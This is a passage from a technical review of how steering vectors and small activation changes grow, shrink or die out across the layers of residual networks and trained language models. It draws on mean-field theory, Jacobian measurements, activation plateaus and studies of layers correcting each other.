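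$$\prod_{\ell=8}^{31}\left(1+\frac{1}{\ell}\right) = \frac{9}{8}\cdot\frac{10}{9}\cdots\frac{32}{31} = \frac{32}{8} = 4$$

The change doubles in size, so its squared size grows fourfold. If every block had kept the first factor of 9/8, the squared size would have grown seventeenfold. The stream's squared length also grows fourfold, from 8 to 32 units, so the absolute gain is 2 and the relative gain is 1.

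The size of the blocks' outputs cancels in this calculation only because of the normalisation. Fischer, Dahmen and Helias (2024) found in *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets* that, without normalisation, the network's output responds most strongly to differences between inputs when each block's output is multiplied by roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$, for $L$ layers. Much larger outputs push the nonlinearity into its flat parts, and much smaller ones leave the blocks with little influence. Singh and Singh proved that the same scaling also keeps the second and higher derivatives bounded.

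### Adding attention

The toy network works on one token at a time. *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) treats the tokens of a random transformer as particles that move as they pass through the layers. To keep the equations manageable, it assumes that all tokens start with the same length and that every pair starts at the same angle. In the ordered phase, the tokens attract each other and collapse onto a line. In the chaotic phase, they repel each other until they are evenly spread.

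In a plain network, $\chi$ determines both whether inputs converge and whether gradients vanish. Cowsik and colleagues found that a transformer needs two exponents, one for the angles between tokens and one for the gradients. Each can be positive or negative, which gives four phases. The gradient exponent applies to steering because gradients and added vectors pass through the same Jacobian. So if tokens become more alike with depth, that doesn't show that an added vector is shrinking.

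The two exponents at initialisation also predicted the test loss at the end of training, and Yang and Schoenholz similarly predicted which of their networks would perform best. These results show that initial propagation affects how well a network trains, but not that the trained network still has the same gains.

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, comes closest to the quantity that steering needs. For a random transformer with normalised block inputs, the average squared gain from block $b$ to the last block $B$ is approximately

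$$\left(\frac{B}{b}\right)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{m}{m+s}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the amounts that a multilayer perceptron and an attention layer add to the stream's squared length, per coordinate, deep in the network. Without attention, $\zeta$ is 1, as in the toy calculation. Attention lowers it because a random network attends to all tokens about equally. If there are $n$ tokens, each receives only $1/n$ of a change at one of them, and the squared sizes of these $n$ small pieces add up to $1/n$ of the original. In a long text, attention therefore makes the stream longer without adding much to the change, and the change shrinks relative to the stream.

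Alekseev compared the recursions behind the formula with measurements in an untrained image transformer of 128 blocks. On real images, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurements in the middle and deep blocks. The test used attention in both directions, whereas language models attend only to earlier tokens. The power law also depended on normalisation: when a tanh-like function replaced it, as in some recent designs, the gain grew faster than any power of depth.

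In steering, however, people often add the same vector at every token. Averaging many copies of one vector gives back the full vector, so attention passes the change on instead of diluting it. The value of $\zeta$ should therefore rise towards 1 once the tokens have become similar.

*Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that hold for every set of weights within given limits, including trained ones, so it does not need to assume random weights. Its "criticality" is a threshold in how fast a block's output can grow with its input, and is unrelated to the edge of chaos. The most that a block can stretch a change has a fixed limit if the block's inputs are normalised, but for attention without normalisation the limit grows with the square of the stream's length. These worst-case bounds are very loose. If each of 24 blocks could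 stretch a change by up to 20%, the bound for all of them together would be a factor of 79, compared with the typical factor of 2 in the toy calculation.

### A baseline for steering vectors

Alekseev's formula gives a baseline gain for a random vector at each depth. With the standard starting weights of the image transformer, $\zeta$ is 2/3. For a random transformer with 26 blocks, as many as Gemma-2-2B has, this gives:

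| Injection layer | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Cosine with the original vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.87 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 13 | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 22 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The first row is rough because the power law is only accurate deep in the network. The cosines in the last column follow from the random directions of the blocks' responses. On average, these responses add nothing along the original vector, so all of the overlap comes from the direct path and the cosine is 1 divided by the absolute gain. These values are a baseline for measuring how far a steering vector turns. For example, if a vector injected at layer 13 has a cosine of 0.79 at the top, it has turned no more than random blocks would turn it.

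The differences between rows are small. Billa's London-to-Paris vector worked at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and did nothing at layer 13. Yet the baseline predicts that the change from layer 13 arrives slightly larger than the one from layer 22 in absolute terms, and only 8% smaller relative to the stream. Ordinary spreading through random blocks therefore can't explain the failure at layer 13. The explanation has to involve the vector's direction at each layer or what the trained blocks do with it.

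Mean-field theory cannot represent either of these. Before training, no direction represents "Paris", and a difference of means has the same expected gain as any other vector of its length. In a random network, the indirect paths push the logits in random directions, so on average they neither raise nor lower the intended token's logit. If later blocks in a trained model convert a steering vector into the form the output layer needs, they learned to do so in training.

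Training also makes the stream grow faster with depth. In a random network, its length grows with the square root of depth, which would make it about 2.5 times longer at layer 26 than at layer 4. This is far less than the growth Srivastava and Kanan report in trained models. Farid found that training makes each layer of the Pythia language models stretch changes more but leaves the stretched directions of successive layers less aligned. A baseline for a real model should therefore come from adding random vectors to that model. A second comparison, with the random-network values, would show how much of the gain is due to training.

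## Do trained language models amplify or damp small changes?

Trained language models amplify some small changes and damp others, depending on their direction. A single layer can make one change ten times longer while shortening most others. These effects don't compound over many layers as one might expect, and the measured gains for steering vectors and similar changes are roughly 8% to 14% per layer. Several studies seem to contradict one another, mostly because they measured different directions or because only some divided by the growth of the residual stream.

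### What training does to each layer

Farid followed two small Pythia models through training, using checkpoints that their developers had made public. There were eleven checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and six of Pythia-160M, which has 12. At each layer, Farid searched for the small change that the layer stretches most, treating the streams of all 16 tokens in a short text as one long vector. The exponents for single layers are relative to the growth of the stream. The figures below are averages over eight prompts:

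| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative exponent, mean over layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Absolute exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

An exponent of 0.75 means that a typical layer of the untrained 70M model roughly doubles the length of the change it stretches most, after allowing for the growth of the stream. By the end of training, the factor is about 10. Every layer stretched changes more at the end of training than at the start, but the exponents of the deepest layers of the 70M model fell at first. Layer 6's exponent, for example, had dropped from 0.53 to 0.22 at step 128. The average exponent was still rising at the last checkpoint, step 143,000.

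The exponent for the whole stack changed much less. In the 70M model, it had settled between 1.11 and 1.18 by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training.

The first two rows of the table use different units, since one is relative and the other absolute. The coherence makes it possible to convert between them. In the trained 70M model, the average absolute exponent of a single layer must be about $1.1/0.36 \approx 3.1$. The difference between 3.1 and 2.32 is the growth of the stream, which comes to roughly a hundredfold over six layers. The most stretched change grows about 700-fold over the same layers. Relative to the stream, then, the whole network stretches it by a factor of ten or less, which is no more than one typical layer can do alone. (Rounding in the published figures makes this a rough estimate.)

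### Why the layers' gains do not multiply

The coherence $\kappa$ is 1 when the layers' largest gains multiply in full, and lower when they do not. Take two layers that each stretch one direction by 4 and halve the direction at right angles to it. What they do together depends on the angle between the direction that the first layer stretches, as it comes out, and the direction that the second layer stretches:

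| Angle | Largest gain of the pair | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 16 | 1 |
| 45° | 11.5 | 0.88 |
| 90° (crossed) | 2 | 0.25 |

When the layers are crossed, the second halves what the first stretched, so the largest gain is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ and $\kappa = \ln 2/\ln 16 = 0.25$. A misalignment of 45 degrees lowers $\kappa$ surprisingly little, because $\kappa$ depends on the logarithm of the gain, which falls only slightly when the gain drops moderately.

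Depth also affects $\kappa$. Suppose every layer stretched its own separate direction by the same factor and left everything else alone. The whole stack would then stretch any change by at most that factor, and $\kappa$ would be 1 divided by the number of layers: 0.17 for the 70M model and 0.08 for the 160M model. The trained values of 0.36 and 0.22 are more than twice as high, so some alignment remains. The lower value for the larger model may partly reflect its greater depth.

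Farid points out that it is unknown whether the same happens in larger models. Another limitation is that the texts were only 16 tokens long. Jaca and colleagues found that the largest gain of attention grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so it would be about five times as large for a 400-token prompt.

### Rotation in early layers, near-symmetry in late ones

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* studies Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, which are much larger models. It computes Jacobians on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and analyzes them mainly through their eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. These models have few such directions because about 98% of the eigenvalues (the stretching factors) come in complex pairs. Each pair describes a plane in which the layer rotates a change while stretching or shrinking it.

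These eigenvalues come from Jacobians averaged over the passages. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows for four open models that an averaged Jacobian can stretch changes quite differently from the individual Jacobians that went into it. The 98% figure may therefore not hold for individual prompts.

The eigendecomposition study measures how much a layer turns the changes it stretches by comparing the 64 directions the layer stretches most with the directions in which they come out. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space, and unrelated directions would give 0.016. In Llama, the overlap rises from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Early layers therefore turn their most stretched changes in almost entirely new directions, while late layers are closer to symmetric and mostly output a change along the same line on which it arrived. This would help explain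 why, in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the average shifts at the final layer fell into roughly three groups of directions, depending on where the steering took place.

The skip connection, the path around the block, accounts for most of the late symmetry. Without it, the overlap stays below about 0.20 at every depth. The block's own response still turns changes in late layers, but it makes up less of the total. For a random change, the response is between 52% and 96% as long as the whole outgoing change, depending on depth. If the response were at right angles to the original change, as it is on average in a random network, these shares would imply gains of 1.17 and 3.7. Late injection should therefore act more through the direct path than early injection, as the equations predicted, but a response half as long as the outgoing change is too large to ignore.

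In Llama's layers 5 to 19, the middle layers where people usually steer, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues are larger than 1 in size. This doesn't show that most steering vectors shrink there, because eigenvalues are a poor guide to stretching in layers like these. For example, the two-coordinate block from earlier, which adds twice the second coordinate to the first, has two eigenvalues of exactly 1 but can make a change 2.41 times as long.

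Three OLMo checkpoints help separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. Before training, the overlap averaged 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones. By the end of training, it had fallen to 0.65 in the middle layers but only to 0.86 in the late ones. The strong turning in the middle layers therefore comes from training.

The study also checked whether each layer stretches the directions in which the previous one writes. In all three models, the overlap between successive layers was at or near chance level. This agrees with Farid's low coherence, except that the layers of untrained OLMo were mismatched too, whereas Farid's $\kappa$ was fairly high before training. These results can both be true because the last layer of untrained OLMo stretches nearly all directions about equally, and if the other layers do the same, the direction of an incoming change doesn't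 matter. Mismatch starts to reduce the total gain once training has concentrated the stretching in a few directions.

### A bottleneck for changes

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how many directions still carry a substantial part of a change at the top. The study counts them with the effective rank. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the product,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

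If two directions have equal gains and all other gains are zero, the effective rank is 2. If the two gains are instead 10 and 1, the effective rank is only 1.06, even though a change along the second direction keeps its full length.

The effective rank is about 436 out of 4,096 for Llama's last layer alone, but 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Gemma's is 5.9 over 42 layers. OLMo's falls from about 326 before training to about 42 after it, so training creates most of this bottleneck too.

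The cause seems to be the part of the Jacobian that its eigenvalues don't capture. In the two-coordinate block, this part is the 2 in the top right corner. Setting the corresponding entries to zero in every layer of Llama, without changing the eigenvalues, raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. Doubling those entries lowered it to 2.5. The same operation hardly affected untrained OLMo.

The study describes the result as only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions surviving to the output. That is too strong. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, calculated the singular values for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, from the embedding to the last layer, on the prompt "The capital of France is":

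| Rank of the direction | Absolute gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 615 |
| 2 | 387 |
| 50 | 31 |
| 4,096 | about 0.000000003 |

A change along the 50th direction grows to 31 times its original length. That gain is small only compared with those of the leading directions, which count for even more in the effective rank because it squares the gains. A steering vector outside the top seven directions may still have a sizeable effect, though any part of it that overlaps with the leading directions will grow much more than the rest.

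The bottleneck also matters less for steering than one might expect from the figure of 6.7, because people rarely add steering vectors at the embedding. The effective rank falls fastest in the early layers, and a vector added at a middle layer skips them.

### Attention, MLP, normalisation and skip connection

Jaca and colleagues measured the parts of a block separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found the same pattern when they repeated the measurements on Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters).

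- **MLP.** The multilayer perceptron's largest gain is above 1 at every layer. Its mean squared gain for random directions is above 1 everywhere except in the first few layers, and both numbers rise towards the top of the network. A mean-field formula that needs only the sizes of the weights and the average activations predicted the random-direction gain well. It was least accurate in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens raised the measured average.
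- **Attention.** Its largest gain is also above 1 at every layer. If the attention weights stay fixed, attention can only mix the changes at different tokens, and any stretching has to come from the matrices applied before and after the mixing. A change that shifts the attention weights can produce further stretching. This would stop if each token attended to just one other, but the attention was far from that concentrated: its entropy stayed between 40% and 80% of the maximum.
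- **Normalisation and skip connection.** Normalisation counteracts the stretching in the other parts, while the skip connection carries the change past the block unaltered.

Normalisation rescales the stream before attention and the MLP act on it, so the first two results don't show that every block amplifies. The DeepSeek model's stream has 1,536 coordinates, so normalisation sets its length to about 39. If the stream has length 390 before normalisation, a steering vector of length 1 at right angles to it reaches the MLP with a length of 0.1. If the MLP triples this, its response has a length of 0.3. Adding that response at right angles to the original vector gives a total length of $\sqrt{1 + 0.09} \approx 1.04$, an increase of only 4%.

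The angle between the response and the original change matters as well. For a change $u$ and a response $Au$,

$$\|u + Au\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|Au\|^2 + 2\,u^\top A u$$

The last term averages zero in a random network, but it can be negative in a trained one. When it is negative, the block's output partly cancels the change, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls *correction*.

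Jaca and colleagues made small changes to the embedding of one token and followed them through the complete network. The changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle, and shrank in the last layers. A random residual network would not shrink them on average, so the late blocks of the trained model must have partly cancelled them. Jaca and colleagues interpret this as the network settling on a next token. Their measurements are consistent with that, but would also fit a network that simply removes unusual disturbances. If the network is settling on a token, a steering vector that pushes towards a plausible token might be damped less. If it is removing unusual disturbances, the damping would depend on how much the vector differs from the late blocks' usual inputs.

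### Gains of injected vectors

The measurements so far concern the most stretched direction or small generic changes. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of actual steering vectors in *One Model, Many Minds*. They trained vectors that make a model take on roles such as mathematician or doctor, and added them at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, at the last token of the prompt. They set each added vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length, then measured the angle between the steered and unsteered activations at each later layer.

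The angle was about 12 degrees at the injection layer and grew steadily to more than 40 degrees at the final layer. With both activations rescaled to length 1, these angles correspond to differences of 0.21 and 0.68, a relative gain of about 3.3. That is around 8% per layer over the 16 layers above Llama's middle. The random-network baseline predicts a relative gain of about 0.9 for a vector injected halfway up, so these vectors had a clearly higher relative gain than a random vector would in an untrained model.

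The growth may be partly due to how Zeng and colleagues made the vectors. Training adjusted them until they changed the model's answers, which favours directions that later layers amplify. A difference of means isn't selected this way, so its gain could be lower. The growth also varied between vectors, and the variation increased with depth. An angle measures only how far the activation has moved, so it could reach 40 degrees while the activation turned towards something other than the intended role.

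Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured how blocks carry forward a change that nobody had selected for its effect. Zhu fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on different tasks and merged pairs of them by adding both sets of weight changes to the original model. The merged model's activations differ from what one would get by adding the two copies' separate effects. This difference was 1.5% to 14% as long as the activation, closer in size to a steering vector than to the tiny changes behind a Jacobian. Zhu passed the activation through a block with and without the difference and found that late blocks carry it forward with an absolute gain of 1.08 per block in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.14 in Llama-3.2-1B.

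Direction mattered here too, with random changes at right angles to Zhu's difference fading about twice as strongly as structured changes. This supports the prediction that random vectors are an unreliable guide to the gain of a particular steering vector, and it suggests that estimates based on them will often be too low.

### Putting the numbers on one scale

The studies look much less contradictory once their results are all in the same form. Each row below gives the factor by which a change grows in one layer, averaged over the layers in question:

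| Model and layers | Direction | Gain | Factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, single layers | Most stretched | Relative | 10 |
| Pythia-70M, whole stack | Most stretched | Absolute | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whole stack | Most stretched | Absolute | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whole stack | Random | Absolute | 1.08 to 1.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, late layers | Difference after merging | Absolute | 1.14 |
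| Qwen2.5-1.5B, late layers | Difference after merging | Absolute | 1.08 |
| 8B models, middle to top | Trained steering vector | Relative | about 1.08 |

The random-direction row is calculated from Islam and colleagues' singular values. They published only some of the 4,096, but these are enough to place the typical gain of a random change between 12 and 53 over the whole network. In the same model and on the same prompt, the most stretched change grows at least eleven times as much as a typical random one.

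A small change can grow in absolute size but shrink relative to the stream. Srivastava and Kanan report that the stream commonly grows by several orders of magnitude. If it grows a hundredfold from the embedding to the top of this Llama model, or about 15% per layer, then the most stretched change grows about 6% per layer relative to the stream, while a random change shrinks by between 2% and 6%.

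The size of the test change can also distort a measurement. When Islam and colleagues changed the embedding by 0.1, the gains followed the order of the singular values. With a change of 0.0000000001, all directions showed similar and very large gains because rounding errors hid the actual effect. One estimate made with a very small change came out above 900, although no gain can exceed 615 in exact mathematics. Averaging over 100 slightly different runs lowered it to about 600. With coarser number formats, rounding affects larger changes too, and in Jaca and colleagues' 16-bit calculations it set a floor of about 0.0005. Steering vectors are far too long for this to affect them directly, but the gains used to predict steering come from small test changes. A reliable test change has to be large enough to stand out from rounding error and small enough for the response to stay proportional.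 For larger changes, a single gain is not enough to describe the response, partly because of activation plateaus, which are regions where even a fairly large change barely affects the output.

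## Why do some changes die out while others of the same size take hold?

As a small change to a real activation grows, the output often stays almost the same until the change reaches a certain size, then shifts sharply over a narrow range of sizes. The flat region is called an activation plateau, and its width depends on the direction of the change. One steering vector may therefore push an activation past the plateau's edge while another of the same length leaves it well inside.

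### Measuring a plateau

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported plateaus in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They took the last token's activation near the bottom of the network and gradually turned it towards another direction, keeping its length fixed. For an activation $a$ and a unit vector $d$ at right angles to it, turning by an angle $\theta$ gives

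$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\; \|a\|\, d$$

They ran the remaining layers on the turned activation, then measured the KL divergence from the original next-token probabilities, or how far a late-layer activation had moved.

With random directions, the KL divergence barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees, where the change to the activation is 0.68 times the activation's length. When the starting point was an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately. The plateau therefore surrounds activations the model actually produces, but not every point near them.

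These are large angles for steering. Adding a vector one-tenth as long as the activation turns the activation by less than 6 degrees, and a vector at right angles to the activation has to be 84% as long to turn it by 40 degrees. A steering vector that works at modest strength must either move the activation off the plateau much sooner than a random vector would, or be added where the plateau is weaker.

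In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps from one prompt's activation to another's. When they moved from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same sentence with "in" in place of "very" in Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then reached a second plateau. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at an almost steady rate, which suggests that similar prompts share one stable region. The change was also almost steady in models with random weights, and the jumps sharpened with training and model size, so models learn these plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, though later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

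### Which random vectors make a fair comparison?

An isotropic random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so most of an isotropic vector's length lies along directions in which activations hardly vary. In GPT-2, isotropic vectors had far less effect than random vectors with a realistic covariance. Almost any vector computed from activations will therefore have more effect than an isotropic one, whether or not it captures a concept.

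Heimersheim and Mendel used the matched covariance for this reason. They found that moving towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than moving towards a matched random point. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then identified a flaw in this comparison. Moving from activation $x$ towards a target $y$ means adding a multiple of $y - x$, which also removes part of $x$, and that removal itself has a large effect. With directions of the form $y - z$, made from two unrelated activations, the real and matched random versions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the finding about directions. The flaw doesn't affect the finding that real activations have wider plateaus than random ones, because that finding compares starting points.

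The natural control for a difference-of-means vector is a vector made the same way from randomly paired prompts. It has a realistic covariance and doesn't subtract the activation being steered, but it contains no consistent concept.

### How plateaus build up over layers

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the source of plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They found that no single layer creates them. Each layer flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the edge between them, and the early layers do this more strongly. A toy model shows how small distortions can add up. Let $t$ be the position between two activations, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and suppose that every layer moves it to

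$$f(t) = t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t(1-t)(2t-1)$$

This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and pushes everything else towards the nearer end:

| Initial position | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

A single layer has little effect on a change, but after ten layers a change of 0.3 has almost vanished, while a change of 0.6 has almost fully taken hold.

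To find which part of the block is responsible for the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of one part at its average over all the steps between the two prompts. Fixing the multilayer perceptrons removed the plateaus completely, while fixing attention made little difference. A version of the model without normalisation still had plateaus. However, its developers had made it by fine-tuning a normalised model, so normalisation could have mattered earlier in training. The Jacobians of the multilayer perceptrons were small on the plateaus and spiked at the edge.

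Heimersheim co-authored all the plateau studies so far, but Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or slightly fewer. They traced circles through pairs of real activations and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed along each circle. The output changed slowly near each activation and quickly in between, forming a barrier. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics usually had no such barrier. The barrier's height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

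Finlayson and colleagues also found that artificial activations tended to shrink as they passed through a layer, while real ones grew. After several layers, the artificial ones began to grow at the normal rate, as if the layers had brought them back to more typical values. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, had already shown that matching simple statistics isn't enough to reproduce a plateau. They built artificial activations from the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few meaningful parts. Even when they copied the typical angles between those directions, the plateaus were weaker than those around real activations.

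### Interference, or ordinary robustness?

Some changes may die out because the network corrects errors, an explanation that motivated most of this research. Many researchers think that language models represent more concepts, or features, than the residual stream has dimensions, which is known as superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to one another, so each active feature also produces a faint signal along the directions of many others. The network has to suppress this interference to keep it from accumulating from layer to layer.

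Suppose the network ignores any change smaller than 0.1 along a feature's direction. A vector pointing in that direction then needs a length of only 0.1 to have an effect. A random vector needs a length of about 6.4, because in a stream of 4,096 coordinates its cosine with any given feature is typically 0.016. Such a threshold would explain both the plateaus and why changes of the same size have different effects in different directions.

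But a well-behaved model without superposition should produce similar curves. The right answer to a prompt rarely depends on small details of wording, so an accurate model's output has to be fairly flat around real activations. If the model also reads information along particular directions, a random vector changes each reading only slightly, while a vector of the same size along one of those directions changes one reading a lot. Neither effect requires interference. This objection is strong, but it explains why a good model should have plateaus, not how the layers produce them.

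### Pure directions and mixtures

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a more demanding test. If a network applies a separate threshold to each feature, a change split between two features should have less effect than a change of the same size to only one.

They made 33 difference-of-means vectors from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", for 14 concepts like gender, wealth and refusal, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They chose 318 pairs of vectors with little overlap and made the two vectors in each pair exactly perpendicular. They then rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards each vector alone and towards mixtures of the two, and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer. They defined the plateau's edge as the angle at which the median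 response over 30 prompts passed half the smaller of the two vectors' largest responses.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the parts of a change along the two vectors when it reaches the edge, and let $x_1$ and $y_1$ be the amounts needed when each vector acts alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the curve

$$\left(\frac{x}{x_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{y}{y_1}\right)^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$ this is an ellipse, and mixtures are as effective as the pure vectors. With a larger $p$ the curve bulges outwards, and mixtures have to be longer. If both vectors reach the edge at length 1, an even mixture of length $s$ has a part $s/\sqrt{2}$ along each. Setting $2(s/\sqrt{2})^p = 1$ gives

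$$s = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

This makes it possible to convert each measured $p$ into the extra length that an even mixture needs:

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra length for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 4% |
| Optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 3% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.8% |
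| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.5% |

The effect is small but consistent. It appeared in six models from different families, at injection layers 2, 5, 10 and 20, and with KL divergence as the measure. Rotating the difference-of-means vectors towards random directions steadily lowered $p$ to 2. For a model's own features, $p$ may be higher, because a difference of means only approximates a feature. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

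The random-prompt row is the most useful for steering. Those vectors come from the same calculation as a difference of means, so covariance alone can't explain why $p$ is higher for vectors that contain a concept. A purely linear response can't easily explain it either. If one Jacobian described the whole response, the squared distance at the later layer would be a quadratic function of the change, which gives $p = 2$ unless the two vectors' downstream effects overlap. Such overlaps could raise or lower $p$ for a particular pair, but they are unlikely to raise it consistently.

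However, the test doesn't settle the argument about superposition. A model with no more features than dimensions, all at right angles, could also apply a threshold to each feature and would then have a $p$ above 2. The 33 vectors are far too few to show that the model gives special treatment to more directions than it has dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness learned in training. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest $p$ and found that some didn't behave like features, so a high $p$ is not enough to identify a good steering vector.

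### Layers that undo the previous one

A change can also die out because the next layer writes something that cancels it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (NeurIPS 2025) shows that this happens during ordinary processing. It calculates the cosine between every pair of layers' additions to the stream for about 100,000 tokens. The average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4. Layers further apart wrote in unrelated or similar directions.

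An average of −0.2 is very unlikely to occur by chance in a stream with thousands of coordinates. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Phi didn't have it. In OLMo, the pattern emerged only later in training.

A negative cosine doesn't prove that one layer is responding to the other, since both could be reacting to the same earlier content. The study therefore scaled one layer's addition between zero and twice its normal size before passing it to the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to the addition. When the addition was removed, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, partly replacing it.

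The correction is selective. Let $A$ be the Jacobian of what the next layer adds. For a change $u$, the part of the response along $u$ depends only on the symmetric matrix $(A + A^\top)/2$. If $u$ is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$u^\top(u + Au) = (1 + \lambda)\,\|u\|^2$$

When $\lambda = -1$, none of the change remains in its original direction, and when $\lambda = 0.5$, the part in that direction grows by half. In the layers that correct their predecessor, the eigenvalues clustered around these two values for the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly. In other layers, they were mostly near zero.

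A change with an eigenvalue of −1 may only have turned, although the study describes this as a full reversal. In the two-coordinate block from earlier, the change $(1, -1)$ is an eigenvector of the symmetric matrix with eigenvalue −1. The block turns it into $(-1, -1)$, which has the same length but is at right angles to the original. A steering vector could therefore still affect the output even if it seems to have disappeared when measured along its original direction.

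A difference of means taken after layer 10 includes whatever layer 10 wrote for the two sets of prompts. If layer 11 normally removes part of that, it will probably remove part of the steering vector too. The study proposes, but did not test, steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged, which one could find from the Jacobian.

It also suggests that a vector may need to exceed the next layer's capacity for correction. A threshold can arise if the correction has a limit. For example, if a layer can cancel at most 2 units, a vector of length 1 disappears and a vector of length 5 keeps 3. Correction in proportion to the change wouldn't create a threshold, because it removes the same fraction at any strength. There is some evidence for a limit, since the correction began to weaken when the earlier layer's addition was more than two or three times its normal size.

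Cancellation between neighbours can't be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus without it. The two may still be related, since multilayer perceptrons do most of the cancelling and also cause plateaus to form.

### What a Jacobian at zero strength misses

The product of Jacobians described earlier gives the response to a very small vector. On a plateau, it can greatly underestimate the response to the same vector at full strength. In the toy model, the slope of $f$ at zero is 0.5, so ten layers have a combined slope of $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$. For an initial change of 0.6, this predicts a final change of 0.0006. The actual final change is 0.97, more than 1,600 times as large.

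Real plateaus are less extreme, since most gains measured in trained models are close to 1 or above. The trained role vectors of Zeng and colleagues even grew steadily, but they were added at the middle layer, which left fewer layers to flatten the response. The understatement should be worst for vectors that are added early and must cross the edge of a plateau before they take effect.

An exact calculation needs the Jacobian at every strength on the way up:

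$$\delta h_m = \int_0^{\alpha} J(h_\ell + s v)\,v\;ds$$

The Jacobian at zero gives only the first point of this integral. Sampling a few more strengths would reveal an edge, but each sample takes about as much compute as a steered run, which removes much of the advantage of predicting the result.

Averaging over prompts can also hide the edge between changes that die out and changes that take hold. If the edge varies evenly across prompts from a strength of 2 to a strength of 6, then a strength of 4 changes half of the outputs. The average effect rises smoothly with strength, even though the output for each prompt changes abruptly. This may be one reason why a vector that works on average does nothing for some prompts.

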